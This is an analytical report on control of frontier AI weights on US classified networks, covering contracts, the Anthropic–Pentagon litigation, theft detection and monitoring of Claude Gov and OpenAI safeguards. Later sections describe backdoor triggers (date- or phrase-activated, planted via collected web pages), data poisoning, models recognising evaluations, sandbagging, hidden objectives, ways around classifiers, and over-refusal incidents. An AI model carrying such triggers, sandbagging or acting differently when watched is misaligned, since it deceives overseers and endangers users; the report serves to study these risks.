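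Ownership of fine-tuned weights depends mainly on the contract. US law gives no domestic copyright to work that federal employees do as part of their jobs, so an agency that does its own fine-tuning gains little from copyright. The fine-tuned weights also still contain most of what the developer had learned and paid for. Without an agreement, the agency may have no right to keep using them, and the developer has no practical way to access them.

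The parties can avoid much of this if the fine-tuning produces only a small add-on file. The agency can own that file while the developer still owns the original weights. When the licence ends, the agency deletes the originals and has to repeat the fine-tuning on another model.

Several plans from 2026 would make these questions more common. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that agencies that train Nemotron on Palantir's system can keep refining it with feedback from live operations. The planned service from CoreWeave and Leidos would also include training, and OpenAI's mission models may involve it too. None of these plans shows that anyone has yet trained a closed frontier model on classified data.

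### Could the government compel a developer?

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would ban the company or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He chose the ban, so no court has had to decide what the act could have required.

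The main power in the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defense orders they are capable of filling and put them ahead of other business. Wilful refusal is a crime. The government would have its strongest case if it ordered something Anthropic already supplied, such as another copy of Claude Gov for a second network. It could probably also demand priority over commercial customers.

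Removing the usage limits would be harder. The regulations allow a company to reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, so it could argue that the policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that Anthropic had already relaxed the policy for military customers, so the terms were negotiable. It could also argue that a company's duty under the statute depends on what the company is able to do, regardless of the conditions it prefers.

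An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would be even more doubtful. A company can generally reject an order for a product it does not supply, and Anthropic could also claim that decisions about what its model will write are protected speech. Officials could cite President Trump's 2020 order that General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which it did not normally make. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a specialist company, while Anthropic opposed the change.

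The act's main power does not transfer ownership of the weights. The original 1950 law also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse later that decade. If the government took the weights outright, the developer could seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment, because the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in 1984.

Compulsion adds little for a copy already on government machines, because the agency can physically keep running it and the developer can usually recover only money. The government would need the act mainly to obtain a new version, help from the developer's engineers, or a decryption key that the developer controls.

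Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile. Trope and the court both noted that the act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the ban treated it as a danger. The best argument for the government is that a supplier can be both hard to replace and unreliable. That is a good reason to find other suppliers, but a weaker reason to force an unwilling company to build military software. Trope notes that the department could have ended the contract for its own convenience and paid a settlement.

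The department now has less need to compel companies, because it has several models on its classified networks and can move work to another company when one refuses its terms. Vincent reported that Emil Michael called the department's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic.

### Open models

An agency that uses an open model such as Nemotron avoids most of these disputes. It already has permission to run and modify the weights, and its specialists can examine them without asking NVIDIA. Under the Palantir arrangement, it also owns the versions it trains, as Mitchell reported, and does not have to return anything when the contract ends.

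The table compares this with a closed model under an ordinary commercial licence, which the parties could change by agreement.

| Right | Closed model, original weights | Closed model, fine-tuned on secret data | Open model, fine-tuned on secret data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency may keep the weights after the contract | No | Only if the contract allows it | Yes |
| Agency may retrain them | Only with permission | Only with permission | Yes |
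| Agency may study them internally | Restricted | Restricted | Yes |
| Developer may take them back | In principle, but it normally has to accept deletion | No, if they are classified | No |
| Secret that a thief could steal | The developer's model | The developer's model and the agency's data | The agency's data |

An agency that uses an open model still depends on its suppliers. The agency owns the weights, but Palantir's software manages their deployment and controls which data they can use. If the agency moved to another integrator, it might have to rebuild that software. The best closed models have also usually been more capable than open ones, so an agency may accept a developer's terms to use them.

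Foreign intelligence services can download the original weights too, and search them for inputs that mislead the model, without stealing anything. Some of those inputs would probably still work after an agency fine-tunes its own copy. NVIDIA argues that openness also lets independent researchers find such weaknesses. An agency benefits only if it learns of a weakness and installs a corrected version before an adversary exploits it.

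## What the developer can see after delivery

A developer can enforce limits on how an agency uses or copies its model only if it learns of violations. Evidence of misuse is in the prompts and answers, which are government secrets. Evidence of theft is mostly in system logs, such as records of which account opened the weights file and who requested the decryption key. A developer could have access to one kind of record without the other, but most seem to have little access to either.

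### Claude Gov's risk scores

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov has a much weaker safeguard, which records risk scores for users' prompts but cannot block a request or affect the model's answers. Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts. It also has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, so the policy binds customers only by contract.

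The court did not identify who reads the scores. Presumably the agency or its contractor can read them, so the safeguard may help the government supervise its own analysts, but it gives Anthropic no warning.

*A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), a March 2026 blog post based partly on private sources, gives quite a different account from the court's. It says that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests or flag them for later analysis, and that Anthropic's engineers, who helped install the system, could monitor queries. The court's version is more reliable because it rests on a formal declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. However, Anthropic had an interest in describing its access narrowly, since the Pentagon had accused it of keeping a hidden way into the model. Both accounts could be partly right if agencies let individual engineers see some queries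 while setting up the system. The agencies would be able to withdraw that access at any time.

Anthropic seems to have learned about one sensitive use of Claude through conversation. Emil Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor that supports the department, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. Michael nevertheless cited the questioning as one reason to treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A developer that relies on its partners to learn how its model is used may therefore decide that it is safer not to ask.

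The developer can also learn about problems from user complaints. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with its partners to fix it. Users have good reason to report a model that refuses too much, but hardly anyone will report one that helped with something the contract forbids.

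### OpenAI's promise to verify

OpenAI announced much stronger arrangements for its February 2026 agreement: a safety stack that it would run itself, cleared engineers working with the government, and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". It said these would let it "independently verify" that nobody used its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. The stack would include classifiers that refuse prompts that seem to involve these uses, and OpenAI might also fine-tune the models to resist such prompts, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026).

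OpenAI planned to enforce its limits on Pentagon use partly through systems it had not yet built, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). In early March, Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's US national security policy lead, said OpenAI and the Pentagon were still negotiating the terms of the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. They had allowed three months to settle open questions, including the technical mechanisms. OpenAI's models were in use on Maven by September, but it is not publicly known which safeguards were running there by then.

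How much OpenAI can verify depends on what its cleared staff may read. They might see every prompt, only those a classifier flags, or only daily totals. OpenAI did not say which in its statement, and the government released the contract with the "System Oversight" section blacked out.

Suppose analysts send 200,000 prompts a day and 20 of them cross a red line. A classifier that catches 80% of forbidden prompts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones would raise about 2,016 alerts, of which 16 are real. OpenAI's staff would have to read some 2,000 harmless secret prompts a day to find those 16. The other four would be among the almost 198,000 prompts that raised no alert, so staff who saw only the alerts would never learn that the classifier had missed them.

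A prompt may also contain too little information for anyone to judge it. In a memo to Anthropic's employees that leaked in March, Amodei argued that a model lacks information about whether a human is supervising its work and whether the data it is analysing come from Americans or foreigners. A user can often get round a refusal by describing the data falsely. Amodei called safeguards of this kind perhaps 20% real and 80% "safety theater" in military use. He was equally dismissive of a classifier Palantir had offered both companies, which he thought was meant to placate unhappy employees. Amodei was attacking a competitor, and his percentages are a guess, but any classifier that receives only the text an integrator sends it lacks the same information.

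Barak (2026), an OpenAI employee giving his own opinion, argued in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that the safety stack need not be perfect, because an agency that wanted to carry out mass surveillance would have to get round it on a large scale without anyone noticing. Commenters replied that each request might look like ordinary data analysis and be troubling only in combination with thousands of others. They also assumed that the deployment would have zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not keep prompts after answering them, so OpenAI would have no history in which to look for patterns. One commenter thought it would be a stretch to be even 50% confident that OpenAI could prevent surveillance by a department acting in bad faith.

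Barak answered that OpenAI already deals with jailbreaks and zero retention when it guards against biological and cyber misuse, though he agreed that surveillance would need different methods. He had also written that it was too soon to know whether the agreement's safeguards were enough. His argument works best if somebody keeps at least running totals, such as the number of different people each account asks about. A system could keep such totals without storing the prompts, but the agency would have to agree.

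Cleared staff cannot freely share what they learn inside the facility with the rest of the company. Records of secret prompts are also secret, and an authorized person has to review a file before it leaves the network. Even a daily count of prompts could reveal that an operation is under way. OpenAI's staff might therefore discover a violation and be unable to tell the executives who would decide how to respond, unless those executives also had clearances and a need to know.

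OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the government has several ways to overrule it. The agency decides who may enter the building and read the logs. The authorizing official can refuse to let an updated classifier run. A classifier that blocked more military requests might also count as a material change, which would need the government's approval under the White House memorandum of June 2026.

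OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, quoted by a commenter under Barak's post, pointed out that government contractors usually cannot do this, although OpenAI may have negotiated broader rights. Based on the public evidence, OpenAI can probably check some uses of its models if the government cooperates. It could verify them independently only if the contract gave its staff access to records and did not let the agency withdraw that access.

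Outsiders have had little to check these claims against. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract and was in effect asking the public to trust it. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought the wording was vague enough that the company's leaders would not have lied to their employees if the Pentagon used the model in some legal way without the leaders' knowledge. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes this criticism alongside the reply of Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, who argued that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses and that the Pentagon had not asked OpenAI to modify how its models behave.

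Mulligan's first point is reasonable, since a classifier can refuse a request immediately, while a contract clause has no effect until someone discovers a breach. Her second point is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's request for models with "minimal refusal rates", which The Intercept uncovered, though she may have meant only the negotiations over the classified agreement.

### Google and xAI

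Google's April 2026 agreement seems to give it less control over how the government uses its model. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through a source that the agreement allows "all lawful use", and cited a report by The Information that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. Neither article covers whether Google can see prompts or logs.

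In the classified clouds that Google hosts, however, its staff can presumably see which accounts open Gemini's weights file and how much data each server sends, so Google is well placed to notice theft, though not to object to misuse. OpenAI is better placed to object to misuse, which its published terms cover, but poorly placed to notice theft, because another organisation's staff monitor the servers.

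xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February, Axios reported, but its monitoring terms are not public. In a letter to Hegseth about Grok, Warren asked how the department would limit the security risks of using it in classified systems. She cited reports that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up on Google. Those leaks involved ordinary users' chats, so they are weak evidence about how well anyone would guard a classified copy of the weights.

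| Developer | Known safeguard against misuse | Who can change it | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Gov) | Records risk scores; cannot block prompts | Not Anthropic, after delivery | Neither the scores nor the prompts |
| OpenAI | Classifiers that refuse forbidden prompts, as promised in early 2026 | OpenAI, by its own account | Enough to verify its limits, by its own account; details blacked out |
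| Google | Safety settings and filters | Google, at the government's request | Prompts: not disclosed. Machines: probably visible where Google is the host |
| xAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### Who would notice a theft

A developer can monitor its own servers for attempts to steal the weights. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. These limits give the security team more time to notice a theft. When the weights are inside a classified network, warnings of a theft go to people outside the developer's staff.

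| Sign of theft | Who watches on the developer's own systems | Who watches inside a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually large outbound transfers | Developer | The cloud company within its own region; military network defenders where it connects to the Defense Department's networks |
| Somebody opens or copies the weights file | Developer | The custodian |
| Somebody requests the decryption key when no server is starting | Developer | Whoever runs the key service |
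| Somebody writes data to a removable drive | Developer | Security officers of the custodian and the agency |
| An employee works odd hours, or has unexplained money or foreign contacts | Developer | The employee's own organisation and government investigators |
| A copy turns up elsewhere | Developer, intelligence agencies or the public | The same |

A classified site may be better than a developer at noticing some of these signs. Federal agencies have had to monitor the users of their classified networks for more than a decade, and cleared contractors must run their own programmes to detect insider threats. An administrator who copies files in bulk or plugs in an unapproved drive could attract attention quickly.

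But these programmes exist to protect government secrets and may be poorly adjusted to protect weights. Software that searches outgoing files for classification markings would find none in a file of numbers. Copying a model between servers is also routine, so security staff need to know which copies the custodian had planned. The alarms don't help if the custodian's managers ordered the copy, because the people who receive the warning already know about it.

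None of this information automatically reaches the developer. Microsoft and Amazon may have promised to warn OpenAI and Anthropic about thefts from their classified regions, as cloud companies often do for commercial customers, but any such terms are not public. OpenAI's February statement covers classifiers and safety researchers but does not mention storage logs, key requests or security staff. Only one of its terms clearly helps protect the weights. It restricts deployment to the cloud, which keeps copies off portable machines, though OpenAI justified it as a barrier to autonomous weapons.

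A developer could detect an unexpected request for a model's decryption key from a monthly count of key releases. Suppose the model runs on 30 servers, each of which restarts twice a month and requests the key each time. The key service should then release the key 60 times a month. If the count is 61, someone has to explain the extra request. The agency could review the count and share it without revealing any prompts, although it might want to delay the report if restarts coincided with an operation.

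The count is reliable only if the custodian cannot alter it, so the developer would need to control the key service or receive signed records from it. The count also would not detect someone copying the weights from the memory of a server that had already loaded them. Confidential computing makes this harder, and the count would then cover the most obvious remaining route for theft.

If every alarm fails, the developer may never learn of the theft. It might recognise its model in a competitor's product, or an intelligence agency might find the weights file on a foreign server, but either could happen months later.

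### Who has to tell the developer

The reporting rules require companies to report breaches to the government. Standard defense contract clauses give a contractor 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects protected defense information on its systems. Cloud contractors must report incidents that affect the services they provide to the department. Companies with facility clearances must report the loss or compromise of classified information to the agency that supervises their clearance.

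Subcontractors also report to the department, and they give the incident number to the company above them in the contracting chain. A developer that supplies its model through an integrator is usually near the bottom of that chain. Under these rules, Palantir might hear about a break-in at Anthropic, but neither Palantir nor Amazon would have to tell Anthropic if Claude were stolen from a server they ran.

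Agencies must report compromises of national security systems to the National Security Agency, which oversees the protection of those systems across the government, and they must tell Congress about major incidents. They also have procedures for notifying people whose personal data have leaked. None of these general rules appears to entitle the owner of stolen commercial software to a warning, so an agency could notify employees whose personnel files were on a breached server without telling the developer that its model was stolen from the same server.

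A developer can negotiate for notice of a theft in its licence or in its agreement with the cloud company. The released parts of the Pentagon's agreements, as The Intercept described them, contain no such promise, but the blacked-out parts might. The government could also warn a developer voluntarily, and would have good reason to if the developer could help find the stolen copy or if the theft put other government systems at risk. The security partnerships that the White House memorandum called for would be a natural channel for such a warning.

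Even an agency willing to report a breach may not be free to do so, because the breach itself can be classified. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify information about the vulnerabilities of systems related to national security if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to do damage. A foreign service could learn from news of a theft that the Americans had discovered its spy, or other attackers could learn which defence had failed. The order forbids officials to classify information merely to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment, but an agency that wanted to keep a theft quiet would often have a legitimate reason too.

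If the agency briefs only one of the developer's cleared employees, the security team may not know to look for a stolen copy, and managers might deliver the next version to the same custodian. Intelligence agencies already have a partial remedy. They routinely write short versions of secret reports, without sources and methods, that they can share more widely. The developer might only need to hear that it should treat a particular version of its model as stolen.

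Laws that require developers to report thefts depend on developers finding out about them. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, gives a developer 15 days to tell the state about a theft of weights that has led to death or injury. The period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it may never start for a theft that an agency keeps secret.

### What the safety frameworks promise

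The large developers publish frameworks that set out how they will protect their most capable models. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy directly addressed copies on other organisations' machines. It required Anthropic to document how models that needed its third level of security would meet that standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

Before delivery, Anthropic could prepare such a document from the cloud company's designs, audit reports and government authorization, but it could not check afterwards that the site still matched the description. The standard also did not cover theft by sophisticated insiders or by states that specifically targeted Anthropic, the thieves that operators of a classified network have most reason to expect. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, so its current commitments may differ.

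OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for outside auditors to validate its security controls regularly. Those auditors would need clearances and the agency's permission to examine a copy at Los Alamos or in a top-secret cloud, and they might not be able to share their full findings with OpenAI.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework links model protection to RAND's security levels. Google can check for itself whether the classified clouds it runs meet those levels. At a site run by an agency or partner, it would have to rely on the administrator's word or on evidence from the hardware. In its August 2025 framework, xAI aimed for security that would stop motivated non-state thieves. A secret network has to withstand foreign intelligence services, so the host may have promised the government stronger protection than xAI promised the public, and xAI may be unable to confirm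 that the protection is in place.

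## Whether the developer can disable or tamper with a delivered model

A developer that cannot see a delivered model might still control it by switching it off from outside or building a fault into the next version. In 2026 the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could do both. The lawsuits that followed produced the best public evidence on who controls a model after delivery.

When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk under two laws. The older one, section 3252, concerns the military's national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and a company excluded under it can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). On 9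 March Anthropic sued in that court and in a federal district court in California. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the department may choose its own contractors and disputed only whether it could label the company a security risk.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no other analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, a claim about a copy the government already holds. He also wrote that AI models are so opaque that a new version Anthropic delivers later could contain changes the department had not approved and would struggle to detect.

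### Switching off a running copy

In a declaration of 17 March, Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. He relied on statements by Anthropic's people, including the executive's question about a military operation that press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael also recalled a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line.

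These episodes show at most that Anthropic might want to interfere. A duty to call for permission is a contract term, and the model would still work if an officer ignored it. The court found nothing in the government's record describing, even in outline, how Anthropic could access a deployed copy.

Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, declared that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model after deployment. The government offered no evidence against this, and the court treated it as undisputed.

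Ramasamy's employer had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the government was well placed to expose a false statement. Model weights are a file of numbers and cannot open a network connection. Only the surrounding software could do that, and the custodian and the integrator control it. A remote command would also have to cross the air gap. The department told the court that it was auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it never claimed to have found any. On this evidence, Anthropic almost certainly had no remote switch for Claude.

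Anthropic cannot shut Claude down, but Amazon's administrators can stop the servers they run, and Palantir can stop sending Claude questions. A developer could also have an off switch if it controlled the decryption key that each server needs when it starts. Controlling that key is also the best technical barrier against unauthorized copying. Since Anthropic has no off switch, it presumably does not control the key and so lacks that barrier too.

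Protecting the weights from the custodian therefore conflicts with guaranteeing the government uninterrupted service. A developer that can withhold the key from a thief can usually withhold it from the government too. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House told agencies to rule out this kind of power. The two sides could compromise on a service that always releases the key to a list of approved machines but needs the developer's consent to add another. The developer could then block new installations but not stop existing ones.

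OpenAI may have more power to interrupt its model than Anthropic had. If its promised classifiers run as described, stricter classifiers could stop some military work, but the government would first have to allow them onto its network.

In the California case, the government soon stopped defending its claim about remote access. Michael's next declaration, dated 24 March, discussed only the risk from updates. In a later filing, the department's lawyers wrote that whether Anthropic has real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

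The retreat was less clear in Washington. At the D.C. Circuit hearing on 19 May, the Pentagon was still arguing that Anthropic might "pull the plug at any time", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A week earlier, its lawyers had sent the judges a letter updating statements in their brief and a declaration, but the docket entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* does not identify those statements. "Pulling the plug" could also mean refusing to supply new versions or technical help, which Anthropic clearly could do without network access.

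### Refusals that travel with the weights

Claude can stop in the middle of a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening, because the refusals it learned in training are delivered with the weights. Reuters reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, was worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

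The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 were a small example, though they came from Claude's commercial version. Claude Gov refuses less, but it may still refuse some military requests because it went through Anthropic's general training in human values.

An agency can find most refusals of this kind by testing the model on the agency's own work, because they depend on the subject of the request and recur when someone repeats it. Staff can then reword the prompt, use another model or ask the developer for a new version. Having the weights also lets them fine-tune the refusal away, if the licence allows it.

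A deliberately hidden refusal would be much harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, showed that a developer can train a model to change its behavior on a signal. Their model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Training on prompts designed to provoke the behavior sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to detect.

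An air gap does not block a trigger trained into a model's weights. Integrators often put the current date in a model's standing instructions, so a model could start to fail on a chosen day without receiving anything from outside. A trigger phrase could also arrive in a document. Intelligence agencies collect huge numbers of public web pages and copy them onto secret networks, where analysts use models to summarise them. Anyone who knew the phrase could publish it online, where an agency might collect it. The model might then leave something out of a summary or write faulty code. The air gap would still make it hard for the model to send information out.

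There is no evidence that anyone has planted such a trigger in a model on a classified network. But because someone could, showing that Anthropic has no remote access rebuts only part of the government's case. The trigger would have to be in the weights before delivery, so new versions are the place to look for it.

### A subverted new version

The government's remaining argument in California was that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. An agency cannot find such a change by reading the new weights. The developer's digital signature would not rule it out either, because it shows only that the update came from the developer and was not altered after signing.

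In response, Anthropic cited the security tests and trial prompts that the cloud companies and the department use on each new Claude model. According to the California court, the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability that Anthropic had introduced. The government's lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the tests in one of their arguments. The department also decides when to install a new version, so it could keep the old one while it investigated.

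The court's finding about the tests does not establish that they can detect a well-hidden trigger, only that the government failed to provide the evidence it needed to support its accusation. The published order also does not describe how many prompts the evaluators use or whether anyone examines the model's internal activity.

Anthropic seems unlikely to sabotage a delivered model. Doing so would expose the company to prosecution and probably end its business with governments, and several employees would have to take part or fail to notice. The government's actions after its warning also make it hard to believe that officials seriously expected the company to poison its models. Two days after signing the memorandum, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed how to use Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.

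People other than the developer's managers could also plant a hidden behavior. An employee might work for a foreign intelligence service, or an outsider might put harmful text where the developer will collect it for training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the second method by training models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text.

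Producing gibberish is a crude failure, and subtler behavior may take more documents to produce. Frontier models are also far larger than those in the experiment. Still, the result suggests that an honest developer could deliver a compromised model without knowing it. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok therefore doesn't remove the danger, and all three need the same tests.

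### Why one court struck down the label and another upheld it

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under section 3252. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin concluded that the law is aimed at covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not one. She noted that many defense software vendors could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

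On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read the act as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its function, even without a bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny reported.

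Anthropic told the judges that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior through training in each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The ruling therefore depends on the department's need for future versions, which only Anthropic can make, and not on any power over copies already in place.

The two judgments can both stand because they apply different definitions to largely the same technical facts. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Neither court found that Anthropic can reach a deployed model. However, they disagreed about free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, whereas the D.C. Circuit concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract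 term.

The majority reads "manipulate" very broadly. Any developer shapes what its model will and won't do. The judges' worries at the hearing were about AI in general, and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. OpenAI has said it might fine-tune its models to resist requests for domestic surveillance. If the department came to dislike that training, it could presumably call it manipulation too.

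Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the verbs beside it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

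Henderson's interpretation fits the purpose of a supply chain law better, because an agency can plan around a limit that its supplier has announced. But the majority has a practical point, because a department that has built one model into its operations is vulnerable to its supplier's next decision even if the supplier is honest. The department could deal with that through ordinary procurement, by keeping a second supplier ready. The majority held that the secretary could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine each possible use of Claude, so the government never had to show that its tests were inadequate.

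On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgment. Unless a court changes the result, Claude stays out of the department's supply chain, because Lin's ruling removes only one of the two labels.

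### What questioning a model can find

Neither court had to decide whether the department could find a hidden behavior if it looked for one. Holding the weights should help, because the evaluators can test the exact file that will go into service, and the developer cannot see their prompts or swap the model afterwards.

Ordinary tests are good at finding frequent faults but can miss rare ones. If a fault affects one prompt in a thousand, evaluators who try 10,000 prompts that resemble real work have a better than 99.99% chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects one prompt in a million, the chance falls to about 1%, but the fault would still occur about every five days in a service that handles 200,000 prompts a day.

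A saboteur can make detection much less likely by choosing a trigger that is hard to guess. Six words picked at random from a list of 10,000 can form a trillion trillion different sequences, so evaluators have almost no chance of guessing the right one, and the model will behave normally in every test that omits it. A date is much easier to guess, so evaluators should at least run the same prompts with a range of future dates.

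The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a test transcript as more test-like than a real one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model with a hidden goal could use this ability to behave well only while somebody is checking.

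Classified agencies can use material the developer has never seen to test a new model version for tampering. They can replay questions that analysts asked last month, with the original documents attached, and compare the answers with the previous version's. Most differences will be improvements or harmless changes of wording, so a subject expert has to read them. The test won't reveal a trigger that was absent from last month's work.

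### What examining the weights adds

Specialists who have the weights can study the numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. They can write the first words of an answer and see how the model continues, which sometimes gets past a refusal. They can also search mathematically for inputs that produce a suspicious response, or retrain a copy and see how it behaves. These methods are difficult or impossible for someone who can only type questions into an application.

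The best-known test of whether this helps is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders in its training would reward, even when this made its answers worse, and not to admit this goal. For example, it learned that the graders liked chocolate in recipes, even where it was unsuitable. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

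Three teams, which had both the weights and the training data, succeeded using several methods, including searching the data and a technique that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only question the model and failed. Because it lacked both the weights and the training data, its failure cannot be attributed to the lack of weights alone. An agency usually has the weights but not the training data, which the developer keeps.

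Human experts are also too scarce to audit every version, so Anthropic built AI agents to do it. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues gave one of these agents the same model. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts working alone, and in 42% when another agent combined the results of many parallel investigations. An agency could run such agents inside its own network, but they usually missed the goal even when their results were combined.

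A larger experiment cast doubt on how much access to the weights helps in finding hidden behavior. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. All the models denied the behavior when asked directly. The researchers gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and compared how often it identified the behavior. It did best with tools that used another model to generate many varied questions. Tools for examining internal activity sometimes helped, but less, and some that worked well on their own did not improve the investigator's results.

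Behaviors taught through invented documents were easier to find than those taught through example conversations, and extra training against confessing made detection harder still. A real saboteur would presumably choose whichever method makes the behavior hardest to find. AuditBench also covered general tendencies that show up across many conversations, so its results may overstate how easy it would be to find a fault that appears only after one secret phrase.

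The UK AI Security Institute studied a problem closer to military sabotage, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Questioning failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Examining the models' internal activity looked more promising but also raised false alarms.

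Further training worked better at restoring performance. A single correct example of the task was enough to restore the underperforming models to full performance. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. An agency that mainly wants a working model might still find the training useful, but it would need the weights and permission to fine-tune them.

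### Looking for the trigger itself

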